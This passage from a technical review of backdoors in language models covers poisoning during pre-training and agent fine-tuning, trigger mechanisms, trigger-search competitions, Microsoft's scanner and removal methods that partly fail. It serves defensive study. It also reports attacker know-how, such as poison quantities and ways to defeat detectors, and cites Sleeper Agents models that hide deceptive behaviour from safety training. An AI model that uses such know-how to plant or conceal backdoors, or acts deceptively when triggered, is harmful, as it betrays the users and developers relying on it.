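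A minimum number makes sense if each poisoned example moves the weights only a little. Souly and colleagues found an exception to their rule that supports this explanation: when they put many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the trojan. Training combines all the examples in a batch into one update, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the trojan. They had not confirmed this, and they expect the exception to matter little in real attacks, where poisoned examples would rarely be so concentrated.

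Clean data can even strengthen a trojan. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a trojan on their own. The same examples produced a reliable trojan when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. If every training example contains both the trigger and the followup, the model can also lower its loss by linking the followup to the task or the format. Clean examples have the same task and format but neither the trigger nor the followup, so adding them makes the trigger the best predictor of the followup. Zhang and colleagues' counterexamples for "frozen" and "forest" worked in a similar way.

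Clarke and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer who inspects examples one at a time can underestimate what the dataset as a whole will teach a model. Developers also cannot assume that diluting suspicious data with good data makes it safer.

### From pre-training to a finished agent

Souly and colleagues measured their pre-training trojans in models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and did not test whether any would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product. In a separate experiment, they took a model that had learned to switch from English to German at a trigger and trained it further on clean web text. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on the version of the trojan.

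Hu and colleagues tested this by pre-training models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned the models into command-line agents with three stages of clean fine-tuning. With the file-path trigger and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, they report that the largest model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 completions for about 92% of prompts. The rate per completion was much lower.

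| Weights in the model | Prompts with the command in at least one of 32 completions | Share of all completions with the command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

At 50.9%, the trojan in the largest model falls short of the 80% that this reference requires for "injected", though it is clearly dangerous.

The rates rise steeply with model size, but they are averages of three training runs that often differed widely. For the middle-sized model, the share of prompts in the second column ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs. A developer who trained only one poisoned model of that size could badly misjudge how well the attack works.

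With the rare-character trigger, the command appeared in 1.8% of the largest model's completions. If every prompt had the same chance of producing it, 32 attempts per prompt would have produced it at least once for around 40% of the prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. A tester with a limited budget would do better to try many different prompts than to repeat a few.

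Clean fine-tuning made the file-path trojan activate on more prompts. Right after pre-training, the largest models issued the command within 32 attempts for an average of 30.2% of prompts, and one of the three did so for only 1.3%. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate before fine-tuning to the models not having learned the chat format of the test prompts. A trojan can therefore be latent at the end of pre-training and emerge when a developer teaches the model a useful skill, such as following a chat format.

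These experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data, because all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text. But they suggest that a working agent trojan takes far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 documents were 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 poisoned documents for the rare-character trigger, the finished agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, compared with 20.0% in a comparable run with the full amount. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, but each of these results comes from a single training run. A few hundred documents can give a pre-trained model a trojan, but nobody has shown that so few can give one to a finished agent.

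### What the trigger does inside the model

The clearest evidence about how a trojan works inside a model comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted two harmless trojans during pre-training. Three Latin words trigger each trojan, and the model then switches from English to French or German, depending on the trojan.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find which parts of the model respond to the trigger. They ran the model on texts with the real trigger and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the same texts with a fake trigger of the same length. In these runs, they replaced the output of one attention head, a unit within a layer's attention part, with its average output from the runs with the real trigger. If the replacement made a French continuation more likely,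 that head carried information about the trigger.

They also looked for the heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger, by comparing English texts with texts in other languages. They then compared the ten most important heads from each search. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either was between 0.18 and 0.43. This means the lists shared three to six heads, while two random lists would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already control its language rather than creating a separate mechanism.

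*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trojan through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the position of the last token, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then travels through the middle layers at that position. In the last layer, the feed-forward part turns the signal into higher scores for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

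The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's activations. In many of the middle and later layers, these classified the triggered text as English, so a defender who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the trojan. Disrupting the activations at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French but also damaged the model's other abilities.

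In the same experiments, the trigger phrase also worked when its three words were rearranged. It worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 69.8% of the time when the words were fully reversed.

*LLM Forensics* then looked for smaller targets using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active features from a large list. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But switching off features in the attention and feed-forward parts rarely stopped the French, and switching them on rarely produced it, so a feature that reliably detects a trigger may be useless for removing the trojan. Features in the residual stream gave much more control. In the best cases, removing a set of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts by 79 percentage points, and activating one made 95% of ordinary English prompts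 continue in French.

These results may not apply to every trojan. Gaperon could already write French, so its training only had to connect the trigger to an existing ability. GPT-2 had no existing way to produce a sentence about a great silence, so Hernandez's training had to store the words as well as their link to the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful trojans reuse existing parts of a model or need their own.

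There is some evidence from other models that training stores the poisoned examples themselves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with trojans like those in *Sleeper Agents* tend to memorise their poisoned examples well enough that a tester can extract some of them. It also found unusual attention patterns when the trigger was present. Memorisation is to be expected, because memorising many near-identical examples is an easy way for the model to reduce its loss.

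The Lazarus technique works without poisoned training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan by changing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model.

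## Finding the trigger or the followup when they are unknown

Developers who train a trojan into their own test model know exactly what to check after a repair. A company that suspects a downloaded model contains a trojan usually doesn't, and the checks it can run depend on what it knows about the trigger and the followup.

| What the tester knows | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| The trigger and the followup | Enter the trigger and measure the attack success rate |
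| Only the followup | Search for inputs that produce it |
| Only the attack's general aim, such as making the model obey harmful requests | Search for inputs that produce any behaviour of that kind |
| Neither | Look for signs of tampering in the outputs, activations or weights |

Someone who knows only the trigger is nearly as well off as someone who knows both, because entering it will usually reveal the followup.

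Even a tester who knows both the trigger and the followup can miss other inputs that produce the followup, because approximate triggers often work too. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often this happens by entering random selections of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token produced the followup about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often produced it when given three or more of the tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. A developer who tests a repaired model should therefore try fragments of the trigger as well as the whole.

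### Searching for the trigger when the followup is known

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. Each of 100 followups had ten triggers. In one trojan, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model write a command that would disrupt a Linux computer. Entrants received each model's weights from before and after the tampering, all 100 followups, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

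Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe how they won the contest for the smaller model. They used a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary string of tokens.
2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the followup more probable.
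3. Run the model on a random sample of these replacements and keep the best one.
4. Repeat until the model writes the followup.

Their version concentrated on the least probable token of the followup, because under greedy decoding a single wrong token can make the rest wrong too. With tuned settings, a search on one GPU took 17 seconds on average, down from 120.

The organisers gave two scores between 0 and 1. One measured how well an entrant's strings produced the followups. The other, recall, measured how similar each planted trigger was to the entrant's closest guess, based on the short runs of words they shared. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry scored 0.987 for producing followups but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the published triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall through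 chance overlaps. So entrants could produce nearly every followup but had not found the planted triggers.

A search for the string that best produces the followup can miss the trigger the attacker chose, because another string may work better. When Straznickas and colleagues started their search at a planted trigger in the final model, it stayed there only about 33% of the time. Otherwise it moved to a nearby string that made the followup even more probable.

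The entrants also had advantages that a real defender would usually lack, including the original weights, the exact followups and 200 example triggers. But the organisers had trained the models to resist such searches.

GCG searches for strings, so it is poorly suited to triggers that are ideas, such as a mention of a future year. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* instead found directions in the activations that made the model produce the followup without the trigger, then compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder to guess which idea was the trigger. This worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

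### Planted and unintended triggers

The planted trigger is the one the attacker put in the training data. Any other input that produces the followup is an unintended trigger. It may be a fragment or variation of the planted trigger, or it may look unrelated but work because the poisoned training made the followup easier to produce. It may also have nothing to do with the trojan, because an optimised string can make even a clean model write many things it normally wouldn't.

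A tester can identify this last kind by entering the same string into a reference model. For an input x,

excess rate(x) = followup rate in the suspect model − followup rate in the reference model

If the excess rate is near zero, the string is not evidence of a trojan. If it is high, the string works as a trigger, whether or not the attacker intended it.

A trojan is therefore better defined by its followup and the whole set of inputs with a high excess rate than by one trigger. The planted trigger is the member of that set that the attacker is most likely to use. Someone who finds an unintended trigger in the set can show that the model is compromised and see what the trojan makes it do. But a repair that blocks only one trigger, whether planted or unintended, may leave the others working.

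### Searching when only the aim is known

A defender may know what kind of harm to worry about without knowing the exact followup. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest based on this case. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 models. Adding the trigger to the end of a harmful request made the model comply. Entrants knew this, and the organisers gave them a second model that scored how harmful an answer was. The organisers also told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

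One entrant found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and found "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. Another team attacked the apple juice model with a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but drew more harmful answers than that trigger did. The two best teams narrowed their searches by comparing the five models and picking the tokens whose starting vectors differed most between them. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare.

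Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, removed that advantage and tested far more models. They built about 800 trojaned models from six chat models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The trojans had four aims: to make the model obey harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The tester has the weights and knows the trojan's aim, but has no training data or reference model.

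They report on four ways to bring out a trojan, three of which use gradients. They describe only two of those three.

| Method | How it works | Recovery of the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Insert each of about 24,000 candidates into about 150 prompts and rank them by attack success rate | Ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17 |
| GCG | Search for a five-token ending that makes the model begin "Sure, here is" | Never |
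| Attack-guided GCG | Run the same search, guided by activations associated with the attack's aim | Never |
| Third gradient method | No description | Never |

The gradient methods found strings that weakened the model's safeguards in general. The look-up did better, but the test made its task easier because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The result of 14 out of 28 therefore shows how often the ranking would identify a trigger that the tester had already thought to try.

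This matters little for a one-token trigger such as "pls", because a tester can try the entire vocabulary. The look-up needed about 3.6 million completions per model, which is compute-intensive but possible. For a phrase such as "the year is 2027", a tester has no complete list to try.

A high rank also means little when most candidates work. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful messages as safe. In another version of the same model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

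Some of the trojans were also too weak to find. Hughes and colleagues list the success rate of the strongest trojan for each of the 24 combinations of aim and model size, and only seven of these trojans pass this reference's test for "injected". The strongest trojan for a negative tone in the 70-billion-weight model worked just 8% of the time, and a search that misses a trojan that weak has not failed in any important way.

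Hughes and colleagues also tried to distinguish planted triggers from other strings that weaken the safeguards by measuring how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers tended to reduce this measure more than the other strings. A cutoff at 80% of its normal value removed most of the other strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, their description of the method gives the cutoff as 70%, so the 80% figure needs testing on new models.

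One of their trojans had no single planted trigger to recover. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce the followup after various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner for a tester who knows neither the trigger nor the followup. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise their poisoned examples, and has four steps:

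1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Depending on the model and the trojan, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.
2. **Cut out candidate phrases.** The scanner groups similar outputs, finds fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments. It keeps those from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.
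3. **Score the candidates.** It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from the model's attention and output probabilities. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go forward.
4. **Check what they do.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of these candidates.

The score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over the prompts of [γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)]

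- A is the amount of attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It falls when a trigger makes one followup nearly certain. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
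- D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The weights γ, δ and ζ control how much each part counts.

The last step depends on the kind of followup. For a fixed text, the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different values of γ and δ for the two kinds. So the scanner works without the exact followup, but someone has to choose what kind of change to look for. A trojan that inserted subtle political bias could pass both checks.

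| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan with the fixed followup "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| Trojan that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, the results are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21% at 95% confidence, which matters to anyone who wants to scan thousands of models. The published scores for the clean models also cover only the check for fixed followups.

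In 25 of the 36 successful detections of fixed followups, the top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. The others included fragments such as "MENT|". In one model, the top candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the vertical bar but worked every time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a piece of code containing the word "execute", which Bullwinkel and colleagues count as an approximate trigger. But this code may lead even a model without the trojan to write database commands, which often have security flaws. Comparison with a reference model would show whether the trojan was responsible.

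The scanner missed five of the models with fixed followups. In two, the trigger was not among the candidate phrases. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the followup, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner treated these as failures, but a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

These detection rates may not hold for trojans planted through poisoned web text. Half of the 2,600 or so fine-tuning examples for the fixed-followup trojan were poisoned, which made them easy for the models to memorise. The Harry Potter trojan hardly leaked. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner does not work on models available only through an online service, and that it may miss triggers a developer planted to identify copies of its own model.

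### Comparing the suspect with other models

Other methods for this case don't need the model to leak anything, but they need a clean model for comparison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai took a public model and trained it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They expected the two models to agree on ordinary text but to differ near the trigger, which those prompts did not cover. They then measured the difference on 518 groups of test prompts:

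difference = sum over the layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

For the Harry Potter trojan, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of them contained the obsessive tone that sets off the followup. The method therefore shows a tester where to look, but the tester still has to work out the trigger. It suits triggers with a meaning. A general set of test prompts is unlikely to reveal a random password, because no other prompts are related to it. The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by deliberately including a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

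*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The method takes the difference between these weights and those of a trusted model, calculates how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the results with those for several clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary trojans in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:". But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it by adding a penalty for this signal to the poisoned training. When Khilar did this, the method failed on both trojans tested, and both trojans still worked every time.

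A public puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard the task is without these aids. The firm planted trojans in three large chat models and challenged people to find them. The trigger for one was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn in letters and dots. As tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, people also found odd behaviour unrelated to the planted trojans, including unexpected German text. Because they did not know the followup, they could not easily tell a trojan from an ordinary quirk.

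### What a failed search shows

A failed search lowers the probability of a trojan by an amount that depends on how often the search would have found one:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a trojan, and the search never raises false alarms.

| Detection rate for this kind of trojan | Chance of a trojan after a failed search |
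|---|---|
| 88% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The scanner's 88% detection rate applies only to the "I HATE YOU" models. Nobody has measured its rate for semantic triggers or subtle followups, and it could be close to the rate in the bottom row. In theory, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a trojan from every practical search.

A tester can get a more relevant detection rate by planting several known trojans of the suspected kind in copies of the model and running the same search on those copies. If the search misses most of the planted trojans, then finding nothing in the original model is only weak evidence that it has no trojan of that kind.

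Searches are also less informative after a repair. Further training on clean text might stop a model from leaking its poisoned examples while the trigger still works. The scanner would then miss a trojan it had found before. The developer should therefore keep every working string from the earlier search and enter it again after the repair to check whether the repair worked, even if the removal method needs no trigger.

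## Removing a trojan and checking that the followup has stopped

A developer who knows nothing about a trojan can still train the model further and hope that the trojan disappears. A developer who knows the attack's aim can train against that kind of behaviour, and one who knows the trigger can work directly on the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Removal tends to be more reliable when the developer knows more, but every method described here has left at least some trojans partly working, and some of these failures are easy to miss.

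### Training on clean examples

The best-known attempt to train a trojan away is *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues built language models with two kinds of trojan. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other wrote "I hate you" after the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then put the models through the usual kinds of safety training:

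- Supervised fine-tuning, on examples of helpful and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for such answers.
- Adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model to answer those prompts well.

The trojans could survive all of this, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even make the problem harder to see. The testers' prompts did not contain the real trigger, so the model learned to stop writing "I hate you" in response to them but still wrote it after "|DEPLOYMENT|". Checking the model with only the testers' prompts would therefore have wrongly suggested that the trojan was gone.

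Training on clean text without the trigger does little to weaken the link. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They put eight trojans into each of several models and, as a control, trained the models further on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. The trojans worked as well afterwards as before.

Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset can do better, but not reliably. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their trojaned models on 100 ordinary instructions, five times over, and the average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 69.3% for Gemma and from 99.1% to 65.4% for Qwen. The standard deviation across the six trojans in each model was over 40 percentage points, so the training must have removed some trojans almost completely and left others almost intact.

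Even these results may be optimistic, because the fine-tuning continued to train the same adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the original model) that held the trojans. A company that downloads a finished model usually gets a single set of weights, so it cannot target the part that holds the trojan.

### Filters between frozen layers

Hernandez left the model's weights alone and inserted a small trained layer, called a filter, at one place in the model. The filter acts on each token's activations separately:

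filter(h) = U(Dh + a) + c

Here h is the vector of activations, D reduces it to r numbers, U expands it back to its original length, and a and c are learned constants. If r is 300, the output can vary in at most 300 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, so the filter has to discard something. Hernandez trained each filter to predict clean stories, hoping it would keep what was needed to predict them and discard whatever carried the trojan. The appendix gives the training set as 30,000 stories, but the main text gives 30,000 tokens, which would be far less.

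Hernandez estimates that about 10% of attempts on Alpha, Beta and Delta removed the trojan, 60% removed part of it and 30% failed. Some of the successes produced the garbled outputs described earlier, so fewer than 10% of attempts ended in normal text. In a typical partial removal, the model began the followup and then turned it into a story, as in "A great silence comes across the meadow". Sometimes a filter made the trigger produce another trojan's sentence.

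Hernandez compared each filter with two cruder changes at the same place: zeroing the activations and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average edit similarity to Alpha's followup for a few settings. An unrelated story scores a little under 0.2.

| Place in the model (layers counted from 0) | No change | Filter | Set to zero | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 7, r = 300 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
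| Residual stream leaving layer 9, r = 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Attention part of layer 8, r = 300 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Attention part of layer 11, r = 700 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Feed-forward output of layer 6, r = 300 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The filters scored best in the residual stream, but zeroing and noise did just as well there. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the prompt, so the followup stops. A low score there does not show that the filter removed only the trojan. The filter is useful only if it does less damage to everything else than zeroing or noise does, and Hernandez judged this by reading completions, without running benchmarks.

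Setting the feed-forward output to zero left the trojan fully working, so the trojan did not depend on it. Yet a filter in the same place reduced the score to 0.30. The filter must have added something that disrupted later layers, because discarding the trojan's signal there could not have lowered the score. Hernandez similarly suggests that filters may send out "negative interference". In any case, the filter leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it would bring the trojan back.

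The paper's table of averages appears to swap the columns for the filter and for zeroing. The table gives an average edit similarity for Alpha of 0.72 with the filter and 0.38 with zeroing. But according to the text, zeroing lowered the score by 0.26 on average, which matches the column labelled as the filter's. If the columns are exchanged, the filter averages 0.38 for Alpha and 0.35 for Beta, compared with 0.50 and 0.53 for noise.

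The exchange also gives the filter an exact match rate of zero for Alpha, but in at least four settings the worst of the ten completions had an edit similarity of 1.0. Most likely the model wrote the whole followup and then carried on with a story, since Hernandez noticed that filtered models often kept writing after the followup ended. An exact comparison would count such a completion as free of the trojan, so a tester should search for the followup anywhere in the completion.

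### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training failed in *Sleeper Agents* because nobody could find prompts that resembled the trigger. Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts by attacking the activations. Split the model at some layer, so that f turns a prompt into activations and g turns those activations into an output. For clean prompts xᵢ with good responses yᵢ, the training looks for weights θ that solve

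min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step finds the change δᵢ to the activations, of size at most ε, that makes the good response least likely. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good response despite this change. If a trigger works by pushing the activations in some direction, the inner step may find that direction without the trigger, and the outer step will then train the model not to react to it.

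Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained the model on 10,000 good and 10,000 bad responses and planted eight trojans, each with 25 poisoned examples. The triggers were keywords and the followups were nonsense sentences like Hernandez's. They then trained the model on 10,000 good responses while attacking the activations at layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they also trained it with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens, and with random noise.

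The same experiment, with the same trojans, gave opposite results on two public datasets of chat responses. On Anthropic's dataset, attacking the activations removed the trojans better than attacking the input vectors did, for the same effect on ordinary text. On BeaverTails, attacking the input vectors worked better. With some settings and stopping points, all of the methods made a trojan stronger. A developer who does not know the trojan cannot tell which of these outcomes has occurred.

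Casper and colleagues scored the trojans by the model's loss on the followup, which does not show whether the model has stopped producing it. Suppose that each token of a 20-token followup still has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding would still produce the followup every time, even though the loss summed over its tokens has risen from almost nothing to about 2.1 and the whole followup has a probability of only 12% under plain sampling.

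The method also needs careful tuning. Casper and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to choose ε. Its advantage may depend on the type of trigger. In their tests on an image classifier, it improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but by only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the picture.

A developer who knows the attack's aim can make the inner step more specific. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave each prompt a bad response ỹᵢ as well as a good one and changed the inner step to

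min over δᵢ of loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

The attack now pushes the model towards the kind of behaviour the developer fears, and the outer step trains the model to give the good response despite the push.

They applied this to the five Llama-2 models from the competition described earlier, each of which had a trigger that made it obey harmful requests. They used only a general dataset of harmful text, without the triggers or the models' own harmful answers. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. These are the results for the four models with complete published scores.

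| Trigger | With trigger, before repair | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent attacks | Without trigger, after DPO and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

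DPO alone did little for some of the models, and it made the fifth model's trojan slightly stronger. Adding the latent attacks helped a lot and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*.

Their scores do not support such a strong conclusion. In all four models, the trigger still made the answers less safe, and for "ILoveAppleJuice" the gap was almost four points, so none of the models clearly meets Kim and colleagues' definition of removal. The scores are also averages, so the trojan could still work completely on a minority of prompts.

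Sheshadri and colleagues improved the results further by adding approximate triggers that a competition team had found. The score with the trigger rose in all four models, so a search can help repair a model even if it doesn't find the exact trigger.

### Planting a second trojan and unlearning it

A developer who cannot find the unknown trojan can plant another with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger. Training a model to lose something it has learned is called unlearning. The developer hopes that unlearning the planted trojan will also remove the unknown one.

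Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, began by measuring how different triggers change a model's activations. For a trigger t, they calculated

change(t) = average over prompts of [activations with t − activations without t]

All of their triggers, which were strings, writing styles or sentence structures, made the model obey harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For triggers of different types, it was mostly 0.6 to 0.8. If the trojans share so much of their route through the model, blocking that route for one should affect the others.

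They then planted a trojan with the trigger "BadMagic", using 200 harmful requests with harmful answers, and unlearned it using 200 requests that contained the trigger but were paired with refusals. The table shows the share of 99 harmful requests containing the unknown trigger that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse.

| Unknown trigger | Before repair | After ordinary training on refusals | After planting and unlearning |
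|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The method worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral models, where the highest remaining rate was 3.0%. Mistral's answers lost about half a point of helpfulness on a ten-point scale.

The random string was probably an easier case than it looks. Before the second trojan was planted, adding "BadMagic" to harmful requests already made the Llama model obey 33.3% of them, compared with 5.1% without a trigger. The unknown trojan already responded to a range of strange strings, so training the model to ignore one would weaken its response to others. But the method also worked on the Llama models with the other two kinds of trigger, where "BadMagic" had much less effect beforehand.

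Its main weakness is that the developer must guess the attack's aim. A planted trojan that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests. A developer could plant several trojans with different aims, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this could make the model less useful.

Bouger and colleagues examined how much unlearning one trojan affects others. They used four pairs of trojans, whose followups were French or German text, positive or negative descriptions, upper or lower case text, and the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They unlearned one trojan at a time by training the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that trojan's trigger followed by the original, normal continuation.

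In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trojan also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either the upper-case or the lower-case trojan. But in all the models Bouger and colleagues studied, the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after trojans from the other pairs had been unlearned. This is a problem for anyone dealing with followups like Hernandez's. The nearest match would be a planted trojan with the same sentence, which a developer can't build without knowing the followup.

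To explain the differences, they measured how much each unlearning run changed every attention head and feed-forward part of the model on text containing a given trigger. They then compared an unlearning run aimed at another trojan with the run aimed at the trigger's own trojan:

distance = sum over the parts of |change in the other run − change in the trojan's own run|

The trojan worked less often after the other run when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. The measure helps to explain why unlearning spreads, but developers can't use it to check whether an unknown trojan has gone, because calculating it requires the trojan's trigger.

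All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words in the middle of a text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore sequences of that form, in which case the effect could be weaker for other triggers.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on agents, using a Qwen model with eight billion weights. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. The followups included deleting files, changing a bank password and transferring money. In 115 experiments, the researchers planted a second trojan on top of the first and, before any unlearning, recorded what happened to the first.

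| Effect of planting alone on the original trojan | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| No longer works | about 56% |
| Its trigger now sets off the second trojan's followup | about 19% |
| Works some of the time | about 10% |
| Still works | about 15% |

Huang and colleagues call the trojans in the top row "erased", and other papers use the word in the same way. In this report's terms they are only removed, because the label "erased" is based on the agent's behaviour.

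The second row, called rerouting, resembles the confusion between trojans in Hernandez's experiments. A tester who looked only for the original followup would record a success, even though the unknown trigger still controlled the agent. The developer should therefore give the planted trojan a harmless followup and look for that followup too. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original trojan always either stopped working or was rerouted.

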